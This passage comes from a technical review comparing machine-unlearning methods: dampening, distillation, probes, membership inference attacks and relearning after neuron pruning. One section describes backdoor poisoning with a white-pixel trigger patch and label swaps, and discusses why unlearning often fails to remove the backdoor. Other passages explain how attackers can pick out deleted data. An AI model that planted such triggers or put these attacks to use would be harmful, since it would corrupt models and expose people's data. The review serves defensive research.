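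The method took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 154 for random relabelling. When 90% of the couches were forgotten, it lost 23 points on the remaining ones, though every rival except fine-tuning lost more. When apples were the forget set, a rival method, AMUN, came slightly closer to the retrained model on apples. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the baselines. For every method, the researchers chose the settings with the lowest forget accuracy among those that kept retained accuracy above 90% and accuracy on the affected class above 70%. This favours the most aggressive setting that passes, which may be why fine-tuning and relabelling ended up at about 94%.

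### A test that found little local damage

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect and found little sign of it. They unlearned 5,000 random images from a ResNet18 trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their baseline resets the neurons that matter most to the forget set, up to 30% of the weights, and retrains only those neurons on retained data. They matched each forgotten image to the most similar retained image of the same class, which gave 4,575 distinct neighbours.

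The baseline fell short of the retrained model by 0.49 points on the whole retain set, but by only 0.31 points on the neighbours. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller for the neighbours because they come from crowded regions of the data, where many similar pictures help the network recover.

This fits the theory better than it first appears, because the neighbours were training pictures and the network trained on them again after the reset, which is when repair should work. The shortfall on new pictures was 2.58 points. Removing random pictures also leaves thousands of similar ones from every class, whereas removing 90% of the couch pictures leaves only 50.

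Their own method subtracts each weight's importance on the retain set from its importance on the forget set before choosing which weights to reset. This cut the shortfall to 0.04 points on the neighbours and 0.64 on new pictures. The first improvement amounts to about 12 pictures. The second is larger, but it comes from a single split of the data, and the retrained model trained for 35 epochs while the original trained for 50.

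Dividing the two importance scores instead of subtracting them worked badly. The network still classified about 90% of the forget set correctly, nearly four percentage points more than the retrained model. The researchers blame weights that hardly matter to either set but still have a high ratio. Dampening and neuron pruning also use such a ratio, so they could have the same weakness.

### Repeated deletion requests

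Small losses can add up when a company handles repeated deletion requests. Chundawat and colleagues used their teacher-based method to remove the rocket, mushroom and lamp sub-classes in turn. After each request, the network's accuracy on both the retained and forget data stayed very close to a retrained model's, and they report hardly any degradation.

Three requests are a short test. In a longer series, if the competent teacher for each new request is the latest unlearned network, any errors it has picked up pass to the next student. If the teacher is always the original model, the company has to keep a network that still holds everything it has promised to delete.

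Dampening has a more basic limit because it only shrinks weights, and no later training restores what they contributed to the retained classes. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that without a repair step, the method can handle only a finite number of requests before retained accuracy starts to fall. Removing rockets changed 1.7% of the weights. If each request selected that share at random, 20 requests would shrink about 29% of the network's weights, though the actual figure would depend on how much the selections overlap.

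The stored importance scores also go out of date. Foster and colleagues argue that the only harm would be to protect some weights that dampening has already shrunk, but outdated scores could also cause too many weights to be dampened. Suppose earlier requests have lowered the network's confidence on the next class to be forgotten from 99% to 90%. The squared gradient on the correct class's logit is then 100 times as large, which raises the importance scores for the forget set, while the stored scores for the full data stay the same. Many more weights could pass the threshold, and each request could do more damage than the last. Recomputing the stored scores would prevent this, but requires the training data that the method was supposed to let the owner discard.

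Neuron pruning has no repair step either, so the same limit applies. UNSIR and teacher-based distillation can recover some of the lost performance each time, as long as the retained data is still available.

### What each method needs

The data requirements below come from the methods' own papers. The times are those Foster and colleagues reported for removing rockets from ResNet18, minus the 111 seconds they needed to load and evaluate a model.

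| Method | Forget set | Retained data | Other requirements | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None | All | None | 1,694 |
| Fine-tuning | None | All | None | 48 |
| Incompetent teacher | All | 30% | A frozen copy of the original model and a random network | 9 |
| UNSIR | Only the class label | A sample | Noise images made from the original model | 27 |
| Random relabelling | All | All | None | 35 |
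| Dampening | All | None at the time of the request | One stored importance score per weight | 9 |
| Neuron pruning | A sample | A sample | Average activity of every neuron | Not reported |

Only retraining, fine-tuning and UNSIR can be used if the forgotten pictures no longer exist, and only dampening can be used if the retained data is gone. The name "amnesiac" needs care in comparisons, because Vahedifar and colleagues use it for the other technique of Graves and colleagues.

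The teacher and dampening times are too close to rank because repeated runs varied by several seconds. Chundawat and colleagues found UNSIR faster than their teacher on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the order here, so the ranking also depends on the implementation and the dataset.

The time savings also shrink on the larger network. When Foster and colleagues removed mushrooms from the vision transformer, retraining took about 1,470 seconds after the same subtraction, and fine-tuning took 950 seconds, nearly two thirds as long. Retraining was probably this quick because it started from a network pretrained on other pictures. The teacher took about 130 seconds and dampening about 180.

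## Does the unlearned network behave like one that never saw the data?

Accuracy depends only on which class a network ranks first, so two networks with the same accuracy on the forget set can differ widely in the confidence of their predictions. A membership inference attack tests for that difference.

Foster and colleagues borrowed their attack from Chundawat and colleagues. The attack is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version whose only input for each picture is the entropy of the network's output.

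Suppose a network sorts pictures into 20 classes. If it gives one class 99% probability for a picture and splits the rest evenly, the entropy of its output is about 0.09. If it gives one class 60% for a second picture and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is about 1.85. An even split over all 20 classes for a third picture gives 3.00. A classifier that flags pictures with entropy below 1.0 as training data would flag the first picture but not the other two.

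These are Foster and colleagues' results for ResNet18, as the percentage of the forget set that the attack flags:

| Model | Rockets, one of 100 classes | Sea, under "natural scenes" | 100 random CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 13.7 | 62.8 | 74.6 |
| Incompetent teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| UNSIR | 1.9 | 80.4 | – |
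| Random relabelling | 29.6 | 4.5 | 25.2 |
| Dampening | 2.2 | 21.8 | 72.7 |

The attack flags more than half of the sea pictures as training data for the retrained model, even though that model never saw a picture of the sea. These false alarms occur because the model trained on other landscapes, which makes it confident about many sea pictures. An unlearned network that behaved like the retrained one would produce about as many. Foster and colleagues therefore define success as matching the retrained model's score, so a score of zero on sea counts as a failure.

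By that standard, no method did well on sea. The incompetent teacher was off by 52 points. UNSIR and dampening were each off by nearly 30, in opposite directions. UNSIR's score probably reflects how little it changed the network, which still recognised 95.5% of the sea pictures. On the vision transformer, dampening's error was in the other direction, with 82.2% flagged compared with 66.0% for the retrained model. Plain fine-tuning came closest on both networks, but it lowered retained accuracy by eight to ten points.

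Relabelling fails differently on rockets. The network misclassified all of them, yet the attack still flagged 30%, because a confident wrong answer has the same low entropy as a confident correct one.

The attack scores also depend heavily on how the original network was trained. Chundawat and colleagues also ran the sea test on ResNet18. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.99, the retrained one 0.88 and the one unlearned with the incompetent teacher 0.42. Comparing an attack score from one paper with a retrained model's score from another is therefore of little use.

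### How unlearning can mark the deleted data

Chundawat and colleagues warn about the Streisand effect, in which an attacker can identify the deleted data from the model's odd outputs. But they treat a lower attack score as better and describe their near-zero scores as a sign of safety. In all ten of their sub-class tests, the unlearned model's attack score was below the retrained model's, by between 0.24 and 0.85. Its ZRF score likewise overshot the retrained model's.

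An attacker can exploit this by treating the pictures that the attack doesn't flag as the deleted ones. When Foster and colleagues removed 100 random pictures from a vision transformer by relabelling, the attack flagged 10.4% of them, compared with 91.8% for the retrained model. If the unlearned network treats other unseen pictures much as the retrained model treats these, an attacker who picked the unflagged pictures from a set of 100 deleted and 100 never-seen ones would get about 90 deleted pictures and 8 never-seen ones. With the incompetent teacher, where the attack flagged 33.5%, the attacker would get about 66 of the deleted pictures.

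The attacker doesn't need access to the original model for this. It is enough to find pictures on which the unlearned model is unusually uncertain, and a method that pushes the model's predictions on every deleted picture towards equal probabilities for all classes creates that uncertainty by design.

### Random examples and the do-nothing method

The original model, with no unlearning, is as close to the retrained model on attack score (the last column of the table) as dampening is. The retrained model scores 74.2%, dampening 72.7% and the original model 75.8%, and before rounding the two gaps are equal to within a hundredth of a point. Forget accuracy is 94.1% for the retrained model, 93.6% for dampening and 95.3% for the original model. On the vision transformer, the original model's attack score is closer to the retrained model's than that of any unlearning method in the comparison, with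 a gap of one point against six for dampening.

The attack is too weak to show that a method has removed these pictures, because it can barely detect them in the original model. It flags 75.8% of them when the network was trained on them and 74.2% when it wasn't. Someone using it to guess which of the two networks they had would be right 50.8% of the time. Foster and colleagues list better measurement on random subsets as future work.

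Hsu and colleagues removed half of a CIFAR-10 class, which is a more revealing test because the original and retrained models differ more on it. The original model misclassified none of the forgotten pictures, the retrained model 9.5%, and the dampened model 66.5%. The good score on 100 random pictures did not carry over to this test, at least with the same settings.

Their attack flagged 95% of the same network's forgotten pictures as training data, compared with 77.5% for the retrained model, so dampening seems to have forgotten too much by one measure and too little by the other. A flaw in the attack may explain the conflict. The attack uses the network's confidence in the right answer, and it trains on retained and test pictures. The dampened network misclassified about 1,330 of the 38,000 retained pictures and 1,140 of the 10,000 test pictures. If the attack trained on all of these,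 the misclassified pictures would include slightly more retained pictures than test pictures. The attack would then treat low confidence as weak evidence that a picture was training data, and would flag exactly the pictures that the network had forgotten.

### A separate attack for each example

The attacks described so far apply one rule to every picture. Hayes and colleagues call these population attacks, and argue that they miss a lot because pictures differ so much in difficulty. For example, a network may be 99% sure of an ordinary photograph of a dog whether or not it trained on it, but only 40% sure of an odd photograph unless it trained on that one, so a single confidence threshold can't work for both.

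Their alternative, U-LiRA, adapts an established attack on ordinary models and builds a separate rule for each example:

1. Train many networks on random halves of the data, so that each example is in about half of them.
2. Apply the unlearning method under test to many different forget sets.
3. For one example, collect the confidence in the right answer from networks that unlearned it and from networks that never saw it. Fit a bell curve to each group.
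4. Given a new network, work out which curve makes its confidence on that example more likely.

The attack first rescales each confidence *p* to $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. The probability that the network once trained on the example is then

$$\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

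where *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ describe the curve for networks that unlearned the example, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ the curve for those that never saw it. Suppose the first curve centres on 2.0 (a confidence of about 88%) and the second on 1.0 (about 73%), both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the network under attack is 85% confident, *φ* is about 1.73 and the probability comes to 72%.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and separately unlearned 40 forget sets from each, producing 10,240 unlearned networks per method. Each forget set held 200 images from one class. For comparison, they used the strongest population attack they could find and gave it an advantage by training it on outputs from the network under attack.

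Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, or after Jia and colleagues' method of fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the weights, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, where guessing would score 50%. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, which would put its accuracy at 60 to 65% if the population attack scored 55%. Both methods therefore remove some of the data's influence, but much less than the usual test implies. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, which gives some support to older comparisons.

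Averages also hide differences between individual examples. Every method made some forgotten pictures easier to identify than they were before unlearning. More than half of the retained examples also became more exposed with SCRUB and with the weight penalty, as did nearly 70% with gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the extra training on retained data, which makes the network fit those examples more tightly. One person's deletion request can therefore reduce the privacy of other people whose data is retained.

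Whether the attack guesses correctly also depends partly on luck. For one forgotten picture, researchers made 100 unlearned networks that differed only in the order of the training data. The attack gave an average probability above 90% that the picture had been in the training set, but it guessed wrong on ten of the networks. The result from a single unlearned network is therefore weak evidence of how safe the method is for a given person.

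They repeated the test on a language model, PaLM 2, with three sets of 100 invented items: random strings, private facts about people, and false answers to ordinary questions. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% on the private facts and the false answers, however long the unlearning ran. The random strings were hard to detect after two epochs of fine-tuning on the retained data, but they then became easier to detect, and by the tenth epoch the attack was as accurate as before unlearning. By then the model assigned them a lower probability than a model that had never seen them would.

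Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by stopping unlearning separately for each of the random strings. They dropped a string from the unlearning batches once the model assigned it a probability as low as expected for a string it had never trained on. The probabilities kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

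Hayes and colleagues concede that few real attackers could train hundreds of comparison networks on the same data, so U-LiRA is more useful for auditing than for predicting what an attacker would do. They did not test the incompetent teacher, UNSIR or dampening, but there is little reason to expect these methods to do better. The incompetent teacher pulls the predictions for every forgotten example towards the same even split across classes, while the retrained model's confidence varies from one example to the next, and a per-example attack detects that mismatch. Dampening applies one threshold to the whole forget set rather than one for each example.

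### Residual knowledge

Hsu and colleagues asked whether an unlearned network that behaves properly on a forgotten picture also does so on slightly altered copies of it. They call the failure residual knowledge, and define it for a picture *x* with label *y* as

$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

where *m* is the unlearned model, *a* the retrained model, and *x′* a copy of *x* with a random change of size *τ*. In practice they make 100 noisy copies and count. If the unlearned model recognises 60 and the retrained model 40, the ratio is 1.5. Anything above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the neighbourhood of the picture better than it should. The score for a forget set is the average over its pictures.

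Hsu and colleagues also prove that unlearned and retrained models will sometimes disagree near a given input, even if the models satisfy the formal definition with *ε* and *δ*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere is close to any region that fills half of it, so a small change to an input can usually reach the region where two models disagree. The probability that the theorem guarantees is at most 2*δ*/(1 − *e*^(−*ε*)), or about 3 in 100,000 with *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.00001, so Hsu and colleagues go too far in calling the disagreement inevitable.

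The experiments are more informative. On half a class of CIFAR-10, with noise too faint to notice, the results fell into three groups:

| Residual knowledge | Methods |
|---|---|
| High, like the original model | Fine-tuning the whole network, or only its last layers, on the retain set |
| Below 1 even without noise | Gradient ascent, dampening |
| In between | SCRUB, fine-tuning with added noise, gradient ascent combined with retained data, retraining only the last layers |

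Dampening's low score reflects the two thirds of forgotten pictures that the network now gets wrong, so it should not count as a success. Hsu and colleagues report that residual knowledge survived dampening on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even though the dampened network misclassified 90% of the forgotten pictures. This may be because the score is an average of ratios. If the unlearned model recognises ten noisy copies of a picture and the retrained model recognises one, the ratio is 10, which is enough to offset nine pictures that the unlearned model never recognises.

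For fine-tuning with added noise, 8.5% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures had a ratio above 1 at a noise level of 0.013, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Hsu and colleagues consider this a significant privacy risk. They leave the retrained model out of the charts because its ratio to itself is always 1, but a second network, retrained from a different random start, would also recognise some noisy copies that the first one missed. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the 8.5% is left-over knowledge and how much is ordinary variation between networks.

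Their remedy, RURK, trains on the retain set while raising the loss on noisy copies of the forget set. It had the smallest average gap to the retrained model on the standard measures, at 2.65 points, compared with 4.84 for SCRUB and 20.65 for dampening. But it overshoots with more noise. At a noise level of 0.031, it misclassified 62% of the noisy copies, while the retrained model misclassified 27%. It disagreed with the retrained model on 53% of them, twice as often as the original model did with no unlearning. Hsu and colleagues regard a ratio below 1 as more tolerable than one above it, but an attacker could add noise to a picture and use the network's failures to tell that the picture had been forgotten, which is another version of the Streisand effect.

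### When the retained data carries the same fault

All these tests assume that the retrained model is the right thing to imitate, which is not true when the goal is to repair a network that learned from corrupted data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that a developer who discovers tampering will usually find only some of the bad examples. The rest stay in the retain set, so retraining teaches the network the same fault. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point.

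They tested two kinds of corruption. The first is a backdoor like the one Jia and colleagues planted, in this case a patch of about three white pixels in the corner of pictures labelled as class zero. In the second, half of the cats are labelled "dog" and half of the dogs are labelled "cat". The developer finds between 10% and 100% of the bad examples, and unlearning succeeds if the network correctly classifies new pictures with the patch, or new cats and dogs.

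Retraining didn't remove the patch backdoor until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned pictures. Only 500 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned, so missing about 100 was enough to keep the backdoor working. Retraining did better on the swapped labels, where accuracy rose steadily as the developer found more of them.

Dampening removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned pictures (50 pictures) had been identified. This is its best result in these tests, and it comes from the lack of further training on retained data, which is usually a disadvantage. But retained accuracy fell by nine points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, and dampening did nothing for the swapped labels. To see why, Goel and colleagues compared how important each weight was for the poisoned pictures and for the rest. With the patch, a few weights were up to 800 times as important for the poisoned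 pictures, while with swapped labels no ratio reached 200. A few weights can store the link between three white pixels and one label, but apparently not the difference between a cat and a dog.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from how the settings were chosen. No correct labels were available for the bad examples, so each setting's score was the average of validation accuracy and the share of bad examples on which the network changed its answer. The second part of the score rises whether the new answer is right or wrong, which favours aggressive settings.

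The incompetent teacher did poorly on both tests. Random answers on the bad examples don't teach the network the right ones, and the other teacher is the original model, which still has the fault and passes it on through the poisoned pictures nobody found. SCRUB also failed on the patch on CIFAR, although it had corrected swapped labels well in Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments, where the forget set contained every mislabelled picture. It succeeded on medical scans with only two possible labels, because moving away from the wrong label there means moving towards the right one.

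According to Hsu and colleagues, a later study, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025), found that poisoning can prevent complete forgetting. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) built on dampening's partial success by making the method less sensitive to outliers. Their version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% and removed poison more reliably.

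*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) trains on the retained data even though this will bring the corruption back, because accuracy would drop too much without that data. The method adds new weights to the network, steers the effect of the corrupted examples into them during unlearning, and then discards those weights. The paper reports that this works for different kinds of corruption, and for different fractions of the corrupted examples discovered, without separate tuning for each.

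## Is the information gone from the network or only hidden?

Accuracy scores and membership attacks use only a network's outputs, which can change while the earlier layers stay the same. The extreme case is the hiding trick that Golatkar and colleagues tested, which only deletes a class from the final layer. A linear probe instead tests what information the hidden activations still contain, and a relearning test measures how quickly further training restores the forgotten ability.

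To probe an image classifier, a researcher replaces the last layer, freezes the rest and trains the new layer on images of all the classes, including the removed class. The new layer can only draw straight boundaries, so it succeeds only if the frozen layers already separate the classes.

High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network retains information from the forgotten class. A network trained on birds, ships and trucks learns features such as wings, sky and metal, which also help to identify aeroplanes, even if it was never trained on any. Good general features also speed up relearning. Both tests therefore need the retrained model as a comparison. A higher probe score or faster relearning than the retrained model's is evidence of leftover information.

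### What linear probes find

In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) use probe accuracy as a "knowledge retention score". They tested AllCNN, a small image network, after various methods had removed one class of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on the retain set cut the network's own accuracy on the forgotten training images from 98% to 7%, but a probe still classified 83% of them correctly. A probe on the retrained model classified 41% correctly, so general features could explain about half of the fine-tuned network's score.

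*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on a more accurate network and included UNSIR. Neither study reports probe scores for the incompetent teacher or dampening. The table gives accuracy on new pictures of the removed class, and the AllCNN columns hold the results from *ESC*.

| Method | AllCNN: outputs | AllCNN: probe | Second network: outputs | Second network: probe |
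|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.90 | 86.40 | 93.98 | 94.02 |
| Retrained | 0 | 44.40 | 0 | 77.35 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 5.53 | 69.57 | 47.67 | 89.71 |
| Random relabelling | 7.93 | 72.97 | 0 | 92.49 |
| SCRUB | 4.50 | 65.53 | 0 | 74.79 |
| UNSIR | – | – | 0.48 | 85.29 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.63 | 83.33 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning with a weight penalty | 0 | 61.12 | – | – |

In AllCNN, the probe for the removed class scored 17 to 39 points higher after every unlearning method than after retraining. Random relabelling did worst in the second network, where the probe scored within two points of its score on the original model, even though relabelling was the most dependable method on accuracy when Foster and colleagues removed whole classes.

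SCRUB fails the comparison in AllCNN, where its probe score is 21 points above the retrained model's, but passes in the second network, where its score is slightly below. The change is mostly due to the retrained model's score, which rose from 44% to 77%, probably because the second, more accurate network had better general features. Without that score for comparison, SCRUB's 75% in the second network would look like a failure.

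The number of removed classes matters too. Gao and colleagues also give probe scores for CIFAR-100 and for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes:

| Classes removed | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Relabelling | SCRUB | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 73.80 | 79.00 | 72.40 | 73.60 |
| 10 of 100 | 75.90 | 60.94 | 74.50 | 72.08 | 66.92 | 67.64 |
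| 20 of 200 | 66.08 | 30.36 | 63.82 | 57.82 | 56.90 | 61.10 |

Gao and colleagues argue that unlearning is often an illusion because a simple probe can recover nearly the original accuracy. In the top row, the probe scores higher on the retrained model than on any other, including the original, so recovery there is not evidence of memory. Training on the other 99 classes is evidently enough for a probe to recognise the forgotten one. The bottom row is much better evidence of memory, because the retrained model's score drops to 30% and every unlearned network stays at least 26 points above it.

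The results of fine-tuning again depend on how aggressively researchers apply it. When Lee, Park and colleagues used it to remove ten classes of CIFAR-100, output accuracy on those classes fell to zero and the probe score fell to 41%, below the retrained model's 55%. In the corresponding test by Gao and colleagues, the fine-tuned network still classified 65% of the removed pictures correctly, and the probe score hardly changed.

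### How the final layer hides a class

For each class, the final layer multiplies the hidden activations by a list of weights and adds a constant, the bias. Suppose a picture scores 8 for "aeroplane" and 5 for "ship". If unlearning lowers the aeroplane bias by 4, the scores become 4 and 5, and the network labels the picture a ship. The picture's hidden activations are unchanged, so a new final layer would recover the class.

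Most unlearning losses depend only on the network's outputs, and changing the final layer is the most direct way to reduce these losses. Lee, Park and colleagues compared each layer's weights in AllCNN before and after unlearning, and found that most of the change was in the final layer with every method they tested.

Gao and colleagues explain why a class is so easy to hide. Late in training, a class's activations cluster tightly around their average, and the final layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. After unlearning, the two still line up for the retained classes but not for the removed one. They prove that if the clustering is perfect, changing only the final layer can bring forget accuracy close to zero without lowering accuracy on the other classes. They then ran existing methods with all the earlier layers frozen and got comparable forget and retained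 accuracy, so those two scores can't show whether a method removed the information or only hid it.

The proposed remedy is to set the final layer's weights for each class equal to that class's average activations. This removes the shortcut, because the loss can then fall only if the activations change. With this change, existing unlearning methods left much less information that a probe could recover.

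Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) examined the bias directly in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*. Several methods for making a five-layer network forget cats pushed the cat bias far below zero. Lowering that bias by hand, with no other change, cut forget accuracy substantially. But the retrained model's cat bias shifts too, since none of its training pictures is labelled "cat". One would therefore expect a negative bias after successful unlearning as well as after hiding, and Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that it is not harmful in itself.

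Their better evidence comes from a score they call selectivity, which they compute from probes at each layer:

$$\text{selectivity} = \big(\text{AUC}_f^{\text{original}} - \text{AUC}_f^{\text{unlearned}}\big) - \big(\text{ACC}_r^{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}_r^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

AUC_f measures how well a probe separates the removed class from everything else, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ACC_r is a probe's accuracy in telling the retained classes apart. Selectivity is the drop in AUC_f minus the drop in ACC_r. If AUC_f falls from 0.98 to 0.78 and ACC_r from 0.90 to 0.85, selectivity is 0.15, or 15 points. A method that edits only the final layer scores zero, and one that damages everything can score below zero.

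Existing methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity when the network had to forget cats and dogs. They included dampening and a distillation method that, like the incompetent teacher, pushes predictions on the forget set towards an even split across classes. The distillation result is hard to interpret because, in the single-class CIFAR-10 tests, the same network still recognised 36% of the removed pictures after that method was applied. The dampening settings are also unclear. Hatami and colleagues give a threshold of 25, which could not select any weight when the removed class is a tenth of the data, although they mention adjusting settings for some datasets.

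### Removing directions instead of weights

Pruning and dampening act on individual neurons or weights, but a network can store a class as a combination of neurons that other classes also use. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and their average values are (1, 1) for a retained class and (1, −1) for the class to be forgotten. Both inputs are equally active in magnitude for both classes, so a score based on average activity would not single out either one. But the retained class's average has no component along the direction (1, −1). If the layer ignores that direction, the retained class's average stays at (1, 1) and the forgotten class's average becomes (0, 0).

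DAMP, the method that Hatami and colleagues propose, applies this idea at five depths in the network:

1. Average the inputs to a layer over the pictures of each class.
2. Take the removed class's average and subtract whatever a combination of the retained averages can reproduce.
3. Scale the remainder to length one, and call this direction *q*.
4. Change the layer's weights so that they respond less to inputs along *q*.

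The fourth step needs no training:

$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\,q q^{\top})$$

*W* is the layer's weight matrix and *I* is the identity matrix. An *α* of 0 leaves the layer unchanged, and an *α* of 1 removes the direction's effect on the layer's output. The strength *α* increases with depth and with how well a probe separates the forget set from the retained data. At the fourth of five depths, a probe accuracy of 90% gives *α* = (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 4/5 = 0.64. Early layers change least because they detect edges and textures that are used to recognize every class.

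When the method removed one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet18, accuracy on that class fell to zero and accuracy on the remaining classes was 86.20%, compared with 85.96% for the retrained model. But removing ten Tiny ImageNet classes from the five-layer network reduced accuracy on the remaining classes from 55% to 35%. The method also assumes that one average describes a class well, which would fail for a class containing very different kinds of picture.

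Hatami and colleagues describe the strength rule as having no settings to tune, but in some runs they raised *α* by hand, for example by 3 at every depth for a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet. An *α* above 1 reverses the signal along *q* instead of removing it. If the rule gave 0.5, the adjusted value of 3.5 would multiply the layer's response along *q* by −2.5, making the reversed signal stronger than the original. This would disrupt the next layers and change the outputs, but a probe could decode the reversed signal as easily as the original.

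Lee, Park and colleagues also remove directions, but only at the last hidden layer. Their method, ESC, collects the activations for the forget set, finds the directions that account for most of them, and projects those out before the final layer. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures, the probe score fell to 9%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The retrained model scored 41%, so ESC removes too much if the goal is privacy. They deliberately chose a different goal, because a person who asks for their data to be removed may object if the model can still recognise it at all.

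The probe is placed after the projection, though, which makes ESC look more effective than it is. ESC doesn't change the weights of the feature layers, which come before the projection. A probe just before the projection would therefore find everything the original model had, and anyone with the weights could put one there.

*pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* (2026) makes a virtue of such a crude edit and offers it as a quick test for other methods. It finds the main directions *U* in a layer's inputs on the forget set and subtracts them from the weights:

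$$W' = W - W U U^{\top}$$

The basic version uses no retained data. Unlike DAMP, it doesn't subtract what the removed class shares with the others, although a second version takes the retain set into account. In a ResNet18 made to forget one CIFAR-10 class, forget accuracy averaged 2%, and accuracy on new pictures was 94.91%, compared with 94.69% after retraining. The edit took under a second, while retraining took 36 minutes. On CIFAR-100, a single picture of the class brought forget accuracy down to 13%, and five brought it down to 3%.

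To forget whole classes, *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* edits only the final layer, so the hidden activations stay identical to the original model's. The edited network still matched the retrained one on the membership attack and nearly matched it on every accuracy measure. If another unlearning method does no better on those measures, its scores are not evidence that it removed anything from the earlier layers. To forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the method edits middle layers instead, and it matched the retrained model less closely, with an average gap of 2.84 points compared with 1.15 for the best rival.

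### Relearning after pruning

Deleting neurons looks more permanent than adjusting a final layer. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether it is. They fine-tuned small pretrained language models for three epochs to mark the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in news text, then tried to delete the concept of a place name.

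They ranked every neuron by how much its average activation on place names differed from its average on other words, and set the top half to zero, far more than the 2% that selective pruning removes at each step. They then retrained the network on the original task and tracked which neurons responded to place names.

The table shows F1 across all four kinds of entity. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

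| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's performance was near-perfect before pruning, useless after it, and near-perfect again within two epochs of retraining. Before pruning, the last layer held 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it held 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier.

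Some neurons came to respond to the concept while still responding to their old one. One in the fifth layer initially responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons that already respond to related words are primed to start representing the concept. They caution that the link is loose, because the scores vary widely between neurons.

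The evidence on location is weaker for DistilGPT2. The paper reports the unpruned model's distribution in two tables, one for place-name pruning and one for random pruning, but the figures differ. The last layer holds 26% of the responsive neurons in the place-name table and 7% in the random one. Each table's "before" column closely resembles the other's "after" column, so one table probably has its columns swapped. If it is the place-name table, the concept moved towards the last layer rather than away from it.

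A bigger problem is that the retraining used the same labelled data as the original training, with every place name marked, so the network was taught the whole task again. DistilBERT had originally learned the task in three epochs, starting from a general-purpose model with no training on it. Getting back to 0.915 in two epochs is not clearly faster, so it does not show that any knowledge of place names survived the pruning. A useful control would be to prune the general-purpose model in the same way before it learns the task, then compare the speeds. Another would be to retrain with only people and organisations marked, then check whether the network can identify place names again.

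The pruning also probably did not remove a particular concept. DistilBERT's F1 fell by 96% overall and by 95% on place names, so the damage was general. In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half of the neurons did far more harm than deleting the half most responsive to place names. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts that matter for the task, but in that case deleting them should have done less harm. The simpler explanation is that their ranking did not find the neurons DistilGPT2 depended on. DistilGPT2 also ended up better than it started, even after random pruning, so part of its recovery came from additional training on a task it had not finished learning.

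The experiment does show that pruning doesn't stop someone who has the weights and labelled examples from retraining the network on the task. Half the neurons were enough to learn it almost as well as before.

### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked the tests on models whose contents were known in advance. He taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, which of 12 cities each of a set of invented people was born in. A retrained model never saw the 48 people in the forget set. He also ran unlearning with the lower layers frozen, so the facts had to remain in those layers whatever the model answered.

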